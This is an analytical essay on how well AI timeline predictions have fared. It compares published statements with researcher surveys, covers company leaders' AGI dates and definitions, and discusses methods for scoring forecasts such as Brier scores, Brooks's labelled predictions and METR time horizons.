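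AI has an even chance of missing a forecast's median date, so a forecaster can miss three such dates without having learned nothing from being wrong. The chance of missing all three is about 0.49³, or 12%, so a forecaster with exactly the right probabilities would have this record about one time in eight.

The example assumes that the forecaster is sure of the 3.5%. Someone less sure should treat each year without AI as a sign that the problem is harder than they thought. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, calculates how much difference this makes. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and has since received only yearly updates on the resources going into the field and the fact that nobody has built AGI.

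The simplest version of Davidson's model uses Laplace's rule of succession, which starts by treating every possible yearly chance of success as equally likely. After *n* years without success, the chance for the next year is 1 / (*n* + 2). After 64 years, from 1956 to 2020, that is 1 in 66. Davidson rejects this version because it gives AI a 50% chance of arriving in the first year, but the estimate also falls with every failed year in the versions he prefers.

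The table compares a forecaster who is sure the yearly chance is 3.5% with one who starts with the same median but is unsure of the yearly chance. The last column uses a version of Davidson's model with a first-year chance of 1 in 21. He would consider that far too high, but it makes the starting medians equal.

| Year of the forecast | Median wait if sure of the chance | Median wait if unsure of it |
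|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 20 years | 20 years |
| 1980 | 20 years | 40 years |
| 2000 | 20 years | 60 years |

In the last column, each year without AI adds a year to the wait. The increase matters less to someone who expected a long wait at the start. If the first-year chance is 1 in 300, Davidson's central value, the median wait rises from about 300 years to about 360 after 64 years without AI.

People who kept saying "twenty years" were either very sure of the yearly chance that AI would arrive or had encouraging evidence that offset the lack of success. AI Impacts calls the similarity of old and new predictions weak evidence that forecasters aren't responding much to what happens. The evidence does seem weak, because there are few early predictions and giving the same answer over time can be reasonable.

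### What should change the answer

Even the first forecaster should revise the 3.5% yearly chance when they learn something new about how hard AI is or how quickly people are making progress. If a method starts solving problems that defeated all the earlier ones, they might double the chance to 7%, which cuts the median wait to 10 years. If a promising approach stalls, they might halve it to 1.75%, and the wait becomes 40 years. Good and bad news could cancel out for a while, but the researchers of the 1970s had mostly bad news, and there are too few forecasts from those years to tell whether they lengthened their timelines.

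Forecast timelines have shortened sharply since 2022. AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median date 13 years earlier than those surveyed the year before. If researchers always predicted AI the same number of years away, the date would have moved one year later. In a post read on the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (March 2026), Alexander wrote that a date in the 2050s, such as Cotra's, no longer seemed plausible, and that the dates under discussion now ranged from the late 2020s to the 2040s. Platt's rule would have put the date at 2056.

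This is hard to explain if forecasters just pick a comfortable number of years. They seem to be responding to what AI systems can do, but they also read one another's forecasts and could all be overreacting to the same news.

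## Do public statements give earlier dates than surveys?

Most of the dates in the MIRI dataset come from people who chose to publish them, whereas a survey also reaches people who would never have written about when AI will arrive. People who publish probably expect AI sooner than their colleagues do, so the dataset's medians are probably earlier than what researchers in general expected. There is too little older evidence to say by how many years. The difference is easier to see today, when heads of AI companies name dates about twenty years earlier than the median expert does in a survey.

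### Who publishes a date?

AI Impacts expects early dates to be over-represented in public statements for several reasons. People tend to state beliefs that they think others don't share. For example, "homeopathy works" gets more Google hits than "homeopathy doesn't work", though that probably doesn't reflect what most people believe. Readers also expect a book or article to tell them something more interesting than "AI is sixty years away". And people worry more about events that are close, so someone who expects AI in ten years has more reason to warn others, and publishers may prefer the more alarming book.

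People who want to surprise should give very late dates as well as very early ones, since "not for five hundred years" is surprising too, whereas predictions made out of worry tend to be early. Overlooking statements like "not by 2029" also skews a collection of predictions toward early dates, as does the tendency of optimists to go into AI research.

Surveys of AI researchers share that last problem, but they should suffer less from the others. Respondents usually agree to take part before they see the questions, so their views on AI have less influence on who answers. Once they have started, they can give an opinion even if it isn't exciting. Most are anonymous, so they can't become known for a bold date. Writing a book takes far more effort than answering a survey, so it mainly appeals to people who care a lot about their message.

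Even a mild bias in who publishes can have a large effect. Suppose researchers' honest guesses have a median of 40 years and follow a log-normal curve, with about two-thirds of them within a factor of two. Suppose also that halving the expected wait makes a person *b* times as likely to publish. The median published guess is then

40 × e^(−*a* × *s*²),

where *a* is log₂(*b*) and *s* is the standard deviation of the logarithms of the guesses, here about 0.69. If *b* is 1.5, the published median is about 30 years, and if *b* is 2, it is about 25. A gap of ten years therefore doesn't require the more patient researchers to stay silent. They only have to be somewhat less talkative.

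### Michie's poll

Sotala looked for such a gap in the 63 answers to Michie's 1972 poll, which Michie published the following year.

| Years until human-level AI | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | More than 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 0 | 1 | 16 | 20 | 26 |

In *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions*, which Armstrong posted for him, Sotala sorted the predictions in the MIRI dataset into the same five groups by rounding each to the nearest option, so anything from 15 to 35 years counted as 20. Michie's respondents still looked clearly more pessimistic. Sotala thought this somewhat supported the idea that mainstream experts expect AI later than experts who volunteer predictions, but he stressed that it was a single data point.

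The post shows the comparison only in graphs, but the original data allow a rough check. Of the 83 predictions that put AI up to 75 years away, about half fall between 15 and 30 years, so the 20-year group would contain over 40% of all 95 predictions, compared with 25% of Michie's answers.

Michie's poll offered no option between 20 and 50 years, which weakens the comparison. Someone who expected AI in 30 years had to pick one or the other. Sotala's rule puts such a person in the 20-year group, but a respondent who took the options as deadlines would have chosen 50, because 20 years would be too soon. The same belief would then count as 20 years in the dataset and 50 in the poll, making the poll's respondents look more pessimistic than they were.

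This problem doesn't affect the last option, more than 50 years, which 26 of the 63 (41%) chose. To match that share, the dataset would need about 39 such predictions. It has 12 beyond 75 years, and the others become less common as the distance grows, so it is very unlikely to have another 27 between 51 and 75. The difference between the dataset and the survey therefore seems real.

It may have another cause, though. Most of the predictions in the dataset date from the 1990s or later, while Michie's respondents answered in 1972. The six earliest predictions in the edited dataset are closer in time to the poll, and all six put AI less than 30 years away. In the poll, at most 37 of the 63 respondents can have expected it that soon, even if everyone who chose 50 years really meant less than 30. The chance that six people picked at random from the poll would all have given such short dates is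 therefore at most 4%. But most of the early predictors wrote in the 1950s and 1960s, before the field lost some of its optimism, so they may have differed from Michie's respondents only because they made their predictions earlier.

Sotala left out surveys taken at AGI conferences because, according to a comment below the post that appears to be his, anyone at such a conference is already "extremely self-selected". Kruel's interviews were somewhat better because he also contacted well-known people in mainstream AI, but he chose some of the others for their work on AGI.

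### Seven surveys

AI Impacts tried to deal with this by comparing each of seven surveys with public statements from similar people, so that AGI researchers, who tend to be optimistic, would be compared with other AGI researchers.

| Survey | Difference in years | Median of the survey | Median of the statements | Closest group in the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kruel, AI researchers | +11 | 2062 | 2051 | AI |
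| Kruel, AGI researchers | −2 | 2031 | 2033 | AGI |
| AGI-09 | +7 | 2040 | 2033 | AGI |
| Future of Humanity Institute | within range | 2050 | 2033–2062 | AGI and others |
| Klein | within range | 2050 | 2030–2062 | Futurists and others |
| AI@50 | within range | 2056 | 2051–2062 | AI and others |
| Bainbridge | +23 | 2085 | 2062 | Others |

AGI-09 and AI@50 were conferences, and Klein's survey is the informal online poll of 2007. When a survey had mixed participants, AI Impacts gave a range for the public statements and checked only whether the survey's median fell within it.

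AI Impacts describes the gap as "on the order of a decade" on its page about the dataset and as "less than a decade" on its page about publication bias. Either description fits the table, depending on how one treats the three surveys within range. The table gives a number for the other four differences, and these average almost ten years. Comparing the three surveys within range with the middle of their ranges gives differences of about −1 to +4 years, which lowers the average for all seven to about six.

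The largest difference is also the least reliable. AI Impacts uses 2062 here as the median for "others", who are neither AI researchers nor futurists, but elsewhere on the same page it gives 2101 for the six "others" who made predictions since 2000, and it doesn't explain the discrepancy. With 2101, Bainbridge's survey would be 16 years earlier than the statements instead of 23 years later. Using 2101 in the three ranges as well would change the average for all seven from about +6 to about −7, so the sign of the overall result depends on the median for this small group.

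Other flaws make the gap look too small. Kruel's interviews count as a survey in the first two rows, but AI Impacts also includes them among the public statements, so some people are compared with themselves. If half of a group's statements came from his interviews, a real gap of 20 years between the averages would shrink to 10. That share is quite possible for recent statements, since his interviews from 2011 and 2012 make up over a third of the whole edited dataset. The statements also look later than they should because they are minPY dates, while surveys often ask directly for the year by which AI has an even chance of arriving.

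AI Impacts calls the comparison a ballpark estimate, and it may be even rougher than that. The rows for people who work on AI modestly support a gap between public statements and surveys, and there are good reasons to expect one, but the table can't show whether the gap is three years or fifteen.

### The 2023 survey

Later surveys are much larger. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. Of these, 1,714 estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined forecast was a 50% chance of this by 2047, if science continued without major disruption.

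Grace and colleagues also asked 774 participants when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. The combined answer was 2116, which is 69 years later than the date for tasks, even though an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks and machines that can do every task should be able to do every job.

Grace and colleagues don't know why the questions about tasks and occupations got different answers. People were told only in the question about tasks to assume that science would continue undisrupted. Before the question about all occupations, they had to estimate dates for four particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, and think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Those steps may have made them notice obstacles that the word "task" doesn't bring to mind.

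A smaller change in wording also mattered. When researchers had to name the year in which machines would have a 50% chance of doing every task, their combined answer was 17 years. When others gave probabilities for fixed dates, such as 10 or 20 years ahead, it was 34 years. Either effect is larger than the decade or so that AI Impacts was trying to measure, so a survey and a set of public statements can easily differ just because of how the survey question was worded.

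Only 15% of the invited researchers took part, so the survey could be affected by the same sort of selection as public statements. To reduce this risk, Grace and colleagues paid participants and revealed little about the subject in advance. They also found that most groups responded at similar rates. Just 7.6% of respondents said they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive, which eases the worry that enthusiasts dominated the survey but also suggests that many answers were not carefully considered.

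### The 2026 panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's regular panel puts more effort into its answers. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys and together wrote over 460,000 words explaining their forecasts.

In April and May 2026, the institute asked the panel about AGI, which it defined as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. Running the system can cost at most five times as much as the human labour. Panellists estimated the probability that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed, and then the year they expected this agreement if it did happen.

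The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a median year for AI's arrival of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. Both groups gave a median chance of 80% that AI would arrive before 2100.

The condition makes the headline dates earlier. If AGI has an 80% chance of arriving this century, its overall chance of having arrived reaches 50% when its chance given that it arrives reaches 62.5%, because 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. The experts' conditional forecast reaches 50% in 2050 and 75% in 2065, so it passes 62.5% in about 2057. This is approximate because it combines medians from different questions, but 2057 is fairer than 2050 to compare with an ordinary prediction.

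### What company leaders say

*2025 in AI predictions*, by Jessica Taylor, collects dozens of public predictions made that year, including statements by Elon Musk of xAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI. In September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spoke about AGI when the company released its model GPT-6 Astra. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind gave a new date the following month.

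| Source | Made in | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk | 2025 | AI smarter than any human at anything | 2025 or 2026 |
| Anthropic | 2025 | AI that matches Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines | Late 2026 or early 2027 |
| Amodei | 2025 | AI better than almost all people at almost all tasks | 2027–2028 |
| Altman | 2025 | AGI | By January 2029 |
| Brockman | 2026 | The "AGI era" | 2026 |
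| Hassabis | 2026 | AI with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind | 2028–2029 |
| Researchers | 2023 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 2047 |
| Superforecasters | 2026 | AGI, as the panel defined it | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Experts | 2026 | AGI, as the panel defined it | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Researchers | 2023 | Machines better and cheaper at every occupation | 2116 |

Every leader's date is earlier than every survey's. But Taylor's list is a convenience sample and favours predictions about the near future, which are quicker to check. She also points out that people who make striking near-term predictions are more likely to expect a lot from AI soon. Her list also includes some later predictions, such as that of Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, who thought AI able to do any intellectual task was still decades away. Many well-informed people who expected AI in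 2045 presumably made no statement that anyone would have collected.

### Do they mean the same thing?

Definitions explain some of the gap. *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) quotes OpenAI's definition of AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is much easier to meet than the panel's definition, which says "every" instead of "most". An AI could satisfy OpenAI's definition while failing at many professions, so Brockman could be right in 2026 and the panel could also be right about 2050.

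Brockman didn't fully commit to that definition either. Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes a report that Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". When a journalist asked if OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, Brockman described the term as a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler concludes that "AGI" has become a marketing term. A coder who recorded 2026 as Brockman's date for human-level AI would make his statement much firmer than it was.

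Physical work is another difference. A machine that does *every* task more cheaply than people needs capable robots, and most of the leaders were talking mainly about thinking. But the panel also excluded physical work, and its experts still said 2050. However, the panel requires the system to be on sale and most panellists to agree that it qualifies, which could add a few years.

Amodei's prediction is the closest match to the panel's question. He thought AI "better than almost all humans at almost all tasks" was quite likely by 2027 or 2028. That standard is about as demanding as the panel's definition, perhaps more so, since he didn't exclude physical tasks. The median expert on the panel gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2039 if it arrives this century, or about 20% overall. Differences in definition can't explain much of that disagreement.

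Among the leaders, stricter definitions did not consistently go with later dates. Musk had the strictest definition and gave the earliest date. Hassabis also sets a high bar. In 2025 he suggested testing whether a system could come up with relativity using only the information Einstein had, and Kanchwala reports in *'It's Soon'* that he has since proposed an "Einstein Test". Yet his date is within a year or so of the one given by Altman, who used the term AGI without a comparable test.

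Some of the gap comes from timing. Hassabis said "three to five years" in June 2026 and "two to three years" in October, according to 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), a Chinese account of his interview with the *Wall Street Journal*. The middle of his range moved from about mid-2030 to the spring of 2029 in four months. The panel answered before either statement, and the researchers surveyed in 2023 answered well before that, so both groups might give earlier dates now, though their dates would have to move a long way to reach 2029.

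### Self-interest or better information?

Company leaders have reasons to say that AI is close, since investors, customers and staff are easier to attract if they believe the product is about to change the world. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes *The Economist*'s suspicion that people make some of the boldest claims "with at least one eye on marketing".

But they also know what their companies plan to build next. People who don't speak for a company can be optimistic too. Anthropic's staff were far more hopeful than the public when they answered its 2026 survey. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) and found that academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the leading AI companies. Such interviews reduce the role of publicity, but neither they nor Anthropic's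 survey can show how much of the optimism comes from better information and how much from self-interest.

A survey can also produce early dates if its participants are self-selected. In the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the median date for AI that beats people at every cognitive task is 2030, much closer to the company leaders' dates than to the expert panel's. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the participants were roughly "junior AI professionals" with views common in the AI safety community. Like the expert panel, they answered a questionnaire, and most had no company to promote. The dates therefore seem to depend more on who gives them than on whether they come from a survey or a public statement.

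Those forecasters were about right on how AI would score on benchmarks in 2025, so poor judgement alone doesn't explain their early dates. The expert panel did worse on at least one such question. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% on one quarterly set of the problems soon after the survey closed. An even sample of experts shows more accurately what experts think, but their opinion can lag behind the technology.

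Surveys are clearly the better source on what researchers believe, as long as one reads the exact wording. It is harder to say which source is better on when AI will arrive. A company leader's date deserves some weight because the leader may have inside knowledge, but less than it would if people who expect later dates were equally keen to announce them. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs another AI company, said in 2025 that AI would learn as well as a person in "five to twenty" years. He has both inside knowledge and a company to promote, and most of his range is later than any date the other leaders gave.

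## How have the predictions fared, and can they be scored?

By 2012, 15 of the 95 timeline predictions had expired, meaning their dates for AI had passed. More have expired since, but at least half are still open, because the median coded date is 2030. That is the 48th date in order, so at most 47 predictions give an earlier year. The oldest predictions have fared worst. In the edited dataset, those made before 2000 have a median minPY of 2024, so about half of them have expired.

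The central dates of the collection, which run from 2030 to AI Impacts' minPY median of 2037, are therefore still untested as of December 2026. Forecasters today disagree about whether such dates are too early or too late. The median expert on the 2026 panel said 2050. But Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They mean roughly that a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human team without AI. That is narrower than human-level AI, but if they are right, the old central dates are more likely to be too late than too early.

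### Expired or wrong?

A prediction whose date has passed is wrong only if AI hadn't arrived by then. This was easy to judge in 2012, when no machine fitted any reasonable description of human-level AI. It will be harder for dates that pass from now on, because few predictors defined what they meant by AI, and the systems of 2026 fit some old descriptions of a thinking machine but not others.

The machine promised in the 1970 *Life* article, for example, would read Shakespeare, tell a joke, play office politics, grease a car and have a fight. Today's language models can do the first two, but they can't physically grease a car. Good's "really useful artificial brain" fairly describes software that many people already use at work. On that reading, it arrived some 40 years after his date of about 1980. Simon's machines capable of "any work that a man can do" still don't exist, so if he meant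 1980, he was at least 46 years too early.

The same problem affects recent predictions. In 2024, Elon Musk said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human the following year. In *2025 in AI predictions*, Taylor marks this as mostly false but adds that "jagged capabilities" make it difficult to evaluate. A system can be far better than any person at some tasks and worse than most people at others.

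Even good measurements of AI ability are of limited help in scoring predictions. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and then works out the task length at which a model fails half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put this "time horizon" at up to 27 hours for public models on tasks with checkable answers, and found that it was doubling about every 3.6 months. The 27 hours are the time a person would need, and the model may take much more or less.

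No particular task length marks the arrival of human-level AI, but if the trend continued, raising the threshold from a month of work (about 170 hours) to a year (about 2,000) would delay the date by only about 13 months. The choice of tasks matters more. METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, but its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Someone who had predicted a machine that programs as well as a person by 2026 would therefore have a good case, but not if the prediction was for a machine with a person's judgement.

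### Why old forecasts are hard to score

Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, tried to find out how accurate forecasts of ten years or more tend to be. He found a few existing studies and commissioned another, but still learned little. He lists seven reasons why, four of which are clearly problems for the MIRI dataset.

Many old forecasts are too vague to judge. Muehlhauser cites one from 1964 that expected "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, and it is unclear whether a chess computer would qualify. The MIRI dataset records Good's 1962 prediction that machines would be able to set off an explosion in science by 1978. Muehlhauser allows that a vague forecast can be plainly false if it fails on every reasonable reading, and Good's does. But the size of his error depends on what counts as an explosion. He was about 45 years too early if AI made one possible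 in the 2020s, and his error is still growing if progress has only been ordinary.

Even a precise forecast can be hard to check if the right records don't exist. To judge a 1967 forecast of how many Americans would be 14 or older in 2000, researchers had to choose between two sources that disagreed, one of which counted only people 15 and over. Kurzweil's date of 2029 for the Turing test could also be hard to check, because somebody has to hold the test and the most capable system may belong to a company that hasn't released it. His bet with Kapor at least has rules for deciding who wins.

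Forecasters have also rarely said how confident they were. Moravec's 1988 prediction of AI by 2010 has failed, but how badly depends on how sure he was. One common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability someone gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25. Moravec's score would be 0.81 if he was 90% sure of AI by 2010, but only 0.25 if he thought it was as likely as not, in which case missing the date was no surprise. A spreadsheet that lists only the date he predicted doesn't show which score applies.

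Finally, forecasts are hard to score because there is usually nothing to compare them with. Muehlhauser suggests using a simple poll of educated people from the same time, or an extrapolation of an existing trend. The *Life* entry, with its coded date of 1975, can be roughly compared with Michie's poll, taken two years after the entry, in which none of the 63 respondents chose five years. Most of the older entries seem to have no poll so close in time. There is also no trend to extrapolate, because human-level AI was absent every year. Always answering "not yet" would have beaten all 15 predictions that had expired by 2012, but it gives no arrival date.

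Muehlhauser adds that most long-range forecasters had little incentive to be accurate, since nobody had a concrete plan to check their forecasts. The bet between Kurzweil and Kapor is an exception.

### Forecasts written to be checked

Rodney Brooks, who has several predictions in the MIRI dataset, published a set that is much easier to check on 1 January 2018. It covers self-driving cars, AI and space travel up to 2050. Brooks (2019) explains that he gives each event a "no earlier than" date, a "by" date or both, or writes "not in my lifetime" if he expects it only after 2049. These labels resemble maxIY and minPY, but he states them without the qualifier "more likely than not".

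| Brooks's label | Nearest AI Impacts term | Proved wrong if | Proved right if |
|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier than 2030 | maxIY of 2029 | the event happens before 2030 | 2030 begins without it |
| By 2030 | minPY of 2030 | 2030 ends without it | the event happens by then |

For example, Brooks expected dexterous robot hands to become generally available between 2030 and 2040, and a robot that seems as intelligent as a dog no earlier than 2048. Every January he colours the forecasts he can judge: green if he was right, red if too pessimistic and blue if too optimistic.

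Unlike a "by" forecast, a "no earlier than" forecast comes true whenever progress is slow, even if the event never happens. Only five of the 14 entries in his AI table have a "by" date, and three of those are about people criticising deep learning, the method behind most current AI. His list therefore has nearly the opposite bias from the original MIRI dataset, which left out people who said "not by 2029".

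Predictions with clear labels are also hard to score when the event is vague. Brooks expected a laboratory demonstration, no earlier than 2023, of a conversational agent that keeps track of long-term context and doesn't easily fall into repeated patterns. ChatGPT came out in late 2022, so scoring this prediction requires deciding how long "long-term" is. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks (2026) announced in mid-2026 that he would keep his annual reviews but drop the tables after eight and a half years, though he had meant to keep them for 32. His reasons were that fewer dates were coming due and many things had gone in directions nobody had expected.

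The annual *State of AI Report* makes riskier forecasts over a shorter period. Each edition ends with about ten forecasts for the next twelve months, which name an event, a threshold and a deadline and are graded a year later. State of AI Report (2026) lists 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among the 69 forecasts graded so far.

That is a score of 48% if only full hits count, 57% with half credit for partial hits, and 67% with full credit. The choice matters even more for the forecasts made in 2025, which had two hits, five partial hits and three misses, and so could score anywhere from 20% to 70%. State of AI Report's *The Calls We Got Right* gives an example of a partial hit. Opposition to data centres became a campaign issue in the United States, but the forecast had also said that it would affect the 2026 election results.

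The authors grade themselves, but they publish a reason for each verdict and never edit the original wording. They also warn against comparing their score with a coin toss, because most of the events were unlikely to happen in any given year. Someone who always predicted that nothing unusual would happen would score well. Many of the wrong predictions were only early. In 2018 they predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip firms would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China, which was wrong in 2019 but right by 2022. An error of three years is large for a one-year forecast but would matter little for one made thirty years ahead.

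Taylor's list is less systematic because it is a convenience sample. She evaluated 12 predictions about 2025, and only one was fully correct: cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's forecast that AI would make little progress on a set of hard tasks. Nine of the others overestimated what would happen. This may partly reflect a selection effect she names, since bold near-term predictions tend to come from optimists.

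One of the nine gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI "o-series" model would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, during 2025. Alpöge proved one of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis, with Anthropic's Claude in November 2026. The forecast had the wrong company and was eleven months too early, but most people in 2024 would probably have expected it to be off by much longer.

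Taylor's list also marked a prediction false before it had expired, which is an easy mistake to make. One forecaster pointed this out in a comment on *2025 in AI predictions*. The original post had given about a 75% chance of success before 1 February 2026, but the list gave the deadline as "within 6 months" and left out the calendar date and the probability.

### Milestones from the 2016 survey

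Surveys avoid some of this selection. The researchers Grace and colleagues surveyed in 2016 also predicted dates for 32 narrower milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a high school essay. Two people scored these predictions in 2023.

Levermore (2023) judged that 10 of the milestones had happened, while the researchers' answers implied that about nine would. Their forecasts had a Brier score of 0.21, only slightly better than the 0.25 they would have got by always answering 50%. But when Levermore randomly shuffled the predicted dates among the milestones, the score worsened to 0.31, so the researchers seem to have known something about which tasks would be easier. Multiplying or dividing every predicted wait by 1.5 also worsened the score.

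Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* found that six milestones had arrived earlier than the median researcher expected and six later, which suggests a lack of bias. The predictions were much less accurate when Grace repeated the survey in 2022 with the same questions. Nine milestones arrived sooner than expected and none later. Some had already happened before the survey, and ChatGPT achieved five more about three months after it, though the researchers had expected those to take four to ten years.

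The true number may be eleven. Alexander's table for the first survey lists transcribing speech as achieved by 2022 and building a 3D scene from video as achieved by 2021. His table for the second survey lists both as not yet achieved, with predicted dates of 2027.

Alexander suggests that people answer with a number of years that sounds right for how hard a task seems. Between the surveys, the typical milestone date moved three years later, halfway between keeping the same date and staying the same number of years away. If people say "six years" for any task of medium difficulty, and the task is solved in 2022, those who said it in 2016 will look prescient and those who said it in 2022 will look foolish. A good score can therefore result from the lucky timing of a survey.

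The even split is also out of date, because a milestone that both scorers listed as not yet achieved in 2023 has since been reached. In 2016, the researchers expected AI to prove theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal in 2066, and in 2022 they expected it in 2037. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came 40 years before the first date and 11 years before the second.

In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected forecasts from 169 superforecasters and experts on subjects such as AI, climate and nuclear war. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the actual outcomes on three AI benchmarks and the International Mathematical Olympiad, and experts had given 24.6%. The forecasters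 were too optimistic about hydrogen and carbon capture, so they weren't cautious about all technology.

The spring 2026 panel made a similar mistake. Its median forecasts put the longest tasks that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year at between 3 and 4 hours on METR's measure. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, while the survey was still open.

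Other forecasters overestimated progress. The scenario *AI 2027*, published in 2025, predicted that the best score on a set of real software problems would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of that year. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* reports that it reached 74.5%. The direction of the error seems to depend on who is forecasting. People known for bold claims have often overestimated progress over the next year or two, while researchers and superforecasters recruited for a study have often underestimated it.

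### Scoring with language models

Language models could greatly reduce the work of reading all these predictions. The closest thing to a test is *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), about a story that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021 describing each year from 2022 to 2026. The evaluator extracted 33 predictions by hand, then had OpenAI's o3-mini do the same. The model produced 29, of which the evaluator accepted 23, including two missed in the manual extraction. The model thus found about two-thirds of at least 35 valid predictions, and the evaluator rejected about a fifth of its entries.

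The model merged separate predictions, skipped whole passages and made up dates. For example, it attached the year 2030 to a passage about China in the chapter on 2024. Invented dates would be especially harmful in a collection like the MIRI dataset, where researchers mainly analyse the dates. The model's grades for correctness, on a scale from 0 to 2, differed from the evaluator's by 0.75 on average, partly because it couldn't search the web. Newer models may well do better, but people make mistakes too. A commenter noticed that two columns in the evaluator's table had the wrong totals, but the commenter's corrected overall total was also wrong.

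The AI Prophecy Index (2025) tracks 56 forecasts by three well-known writers on AI. Its assessments are "AI-assisted", and it rightly advises readers to check them against the sources. For example, it counts as confirmed a forecast that big technology companies would earn over $100 billion a year from AI by mid-2026. It bases this on the entire revenue of three cloud businesses, although the companies don't disclose how much of that revenue came from AI.

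Forecasts are easier to score when the forecaster has planned for it. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) contains ten forecasts, five given about an 80% chance of coming true by the end of the year and five given about 20%. The forecaster later graded them with a lot of help from language models. If the probabilities are right, about four of the first five should come true and about one of the others. Ten forecasts are too few for a precise test, but they avoid the problem of predictions that don't state a confidence level.

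### From one year to several decades

These records show how well people predict the next few years of AI, which may have little to do with how well they predict human-level AI. In the survey that Epoch AI analysed, people who expected machines to beat humans at every task by 2030 predicted 2025 about as accurately as people who expected it later. This makes sense if the two groups disagree mainly about what the benchmarks mean. Two people can both expect a score of 80% next year but disagree about whether that score would mean human-level AI is close.

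The same survey shows that the connection can be loose even over one year. The median forecast for a benchmark of very hard mathematics was almost exactly right (40%, against an actual 40.7%), but the median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of three leading AI companies was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on the first 38 questions had almost no correlation with their views on the risk of catastrophe by 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute will learn more in 2030, when further questions can be scored. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. Naming a judge avoids the need for an agreed definition, as long as the judge is still willing and able to answer.

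Research on longer forecasts is scarce. The political scientist Philip Tetlock asked experts about events up to 25 years away, but most of the "long-term" forecasts he could score when he published his results in 2005 were for three to five years. Muehlhauser found that accuracy in Tetlock's study fell towards chance, but by less than he had assumed. His assumption came from the common claim that the study shows experts do no better than chance after about five years.

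The arrival of human-level AI would settle many of the open dates in the MIRI dataset at once. If it arrives in 2035, everyone who predicted 2035 will be right, including people who copied the date from a friend or chose it because they would retire that year. The 69 forecasts in the *State of AI Report*, by contrast, were about many different events, so a lucky guess on one doesn't help with the rest.
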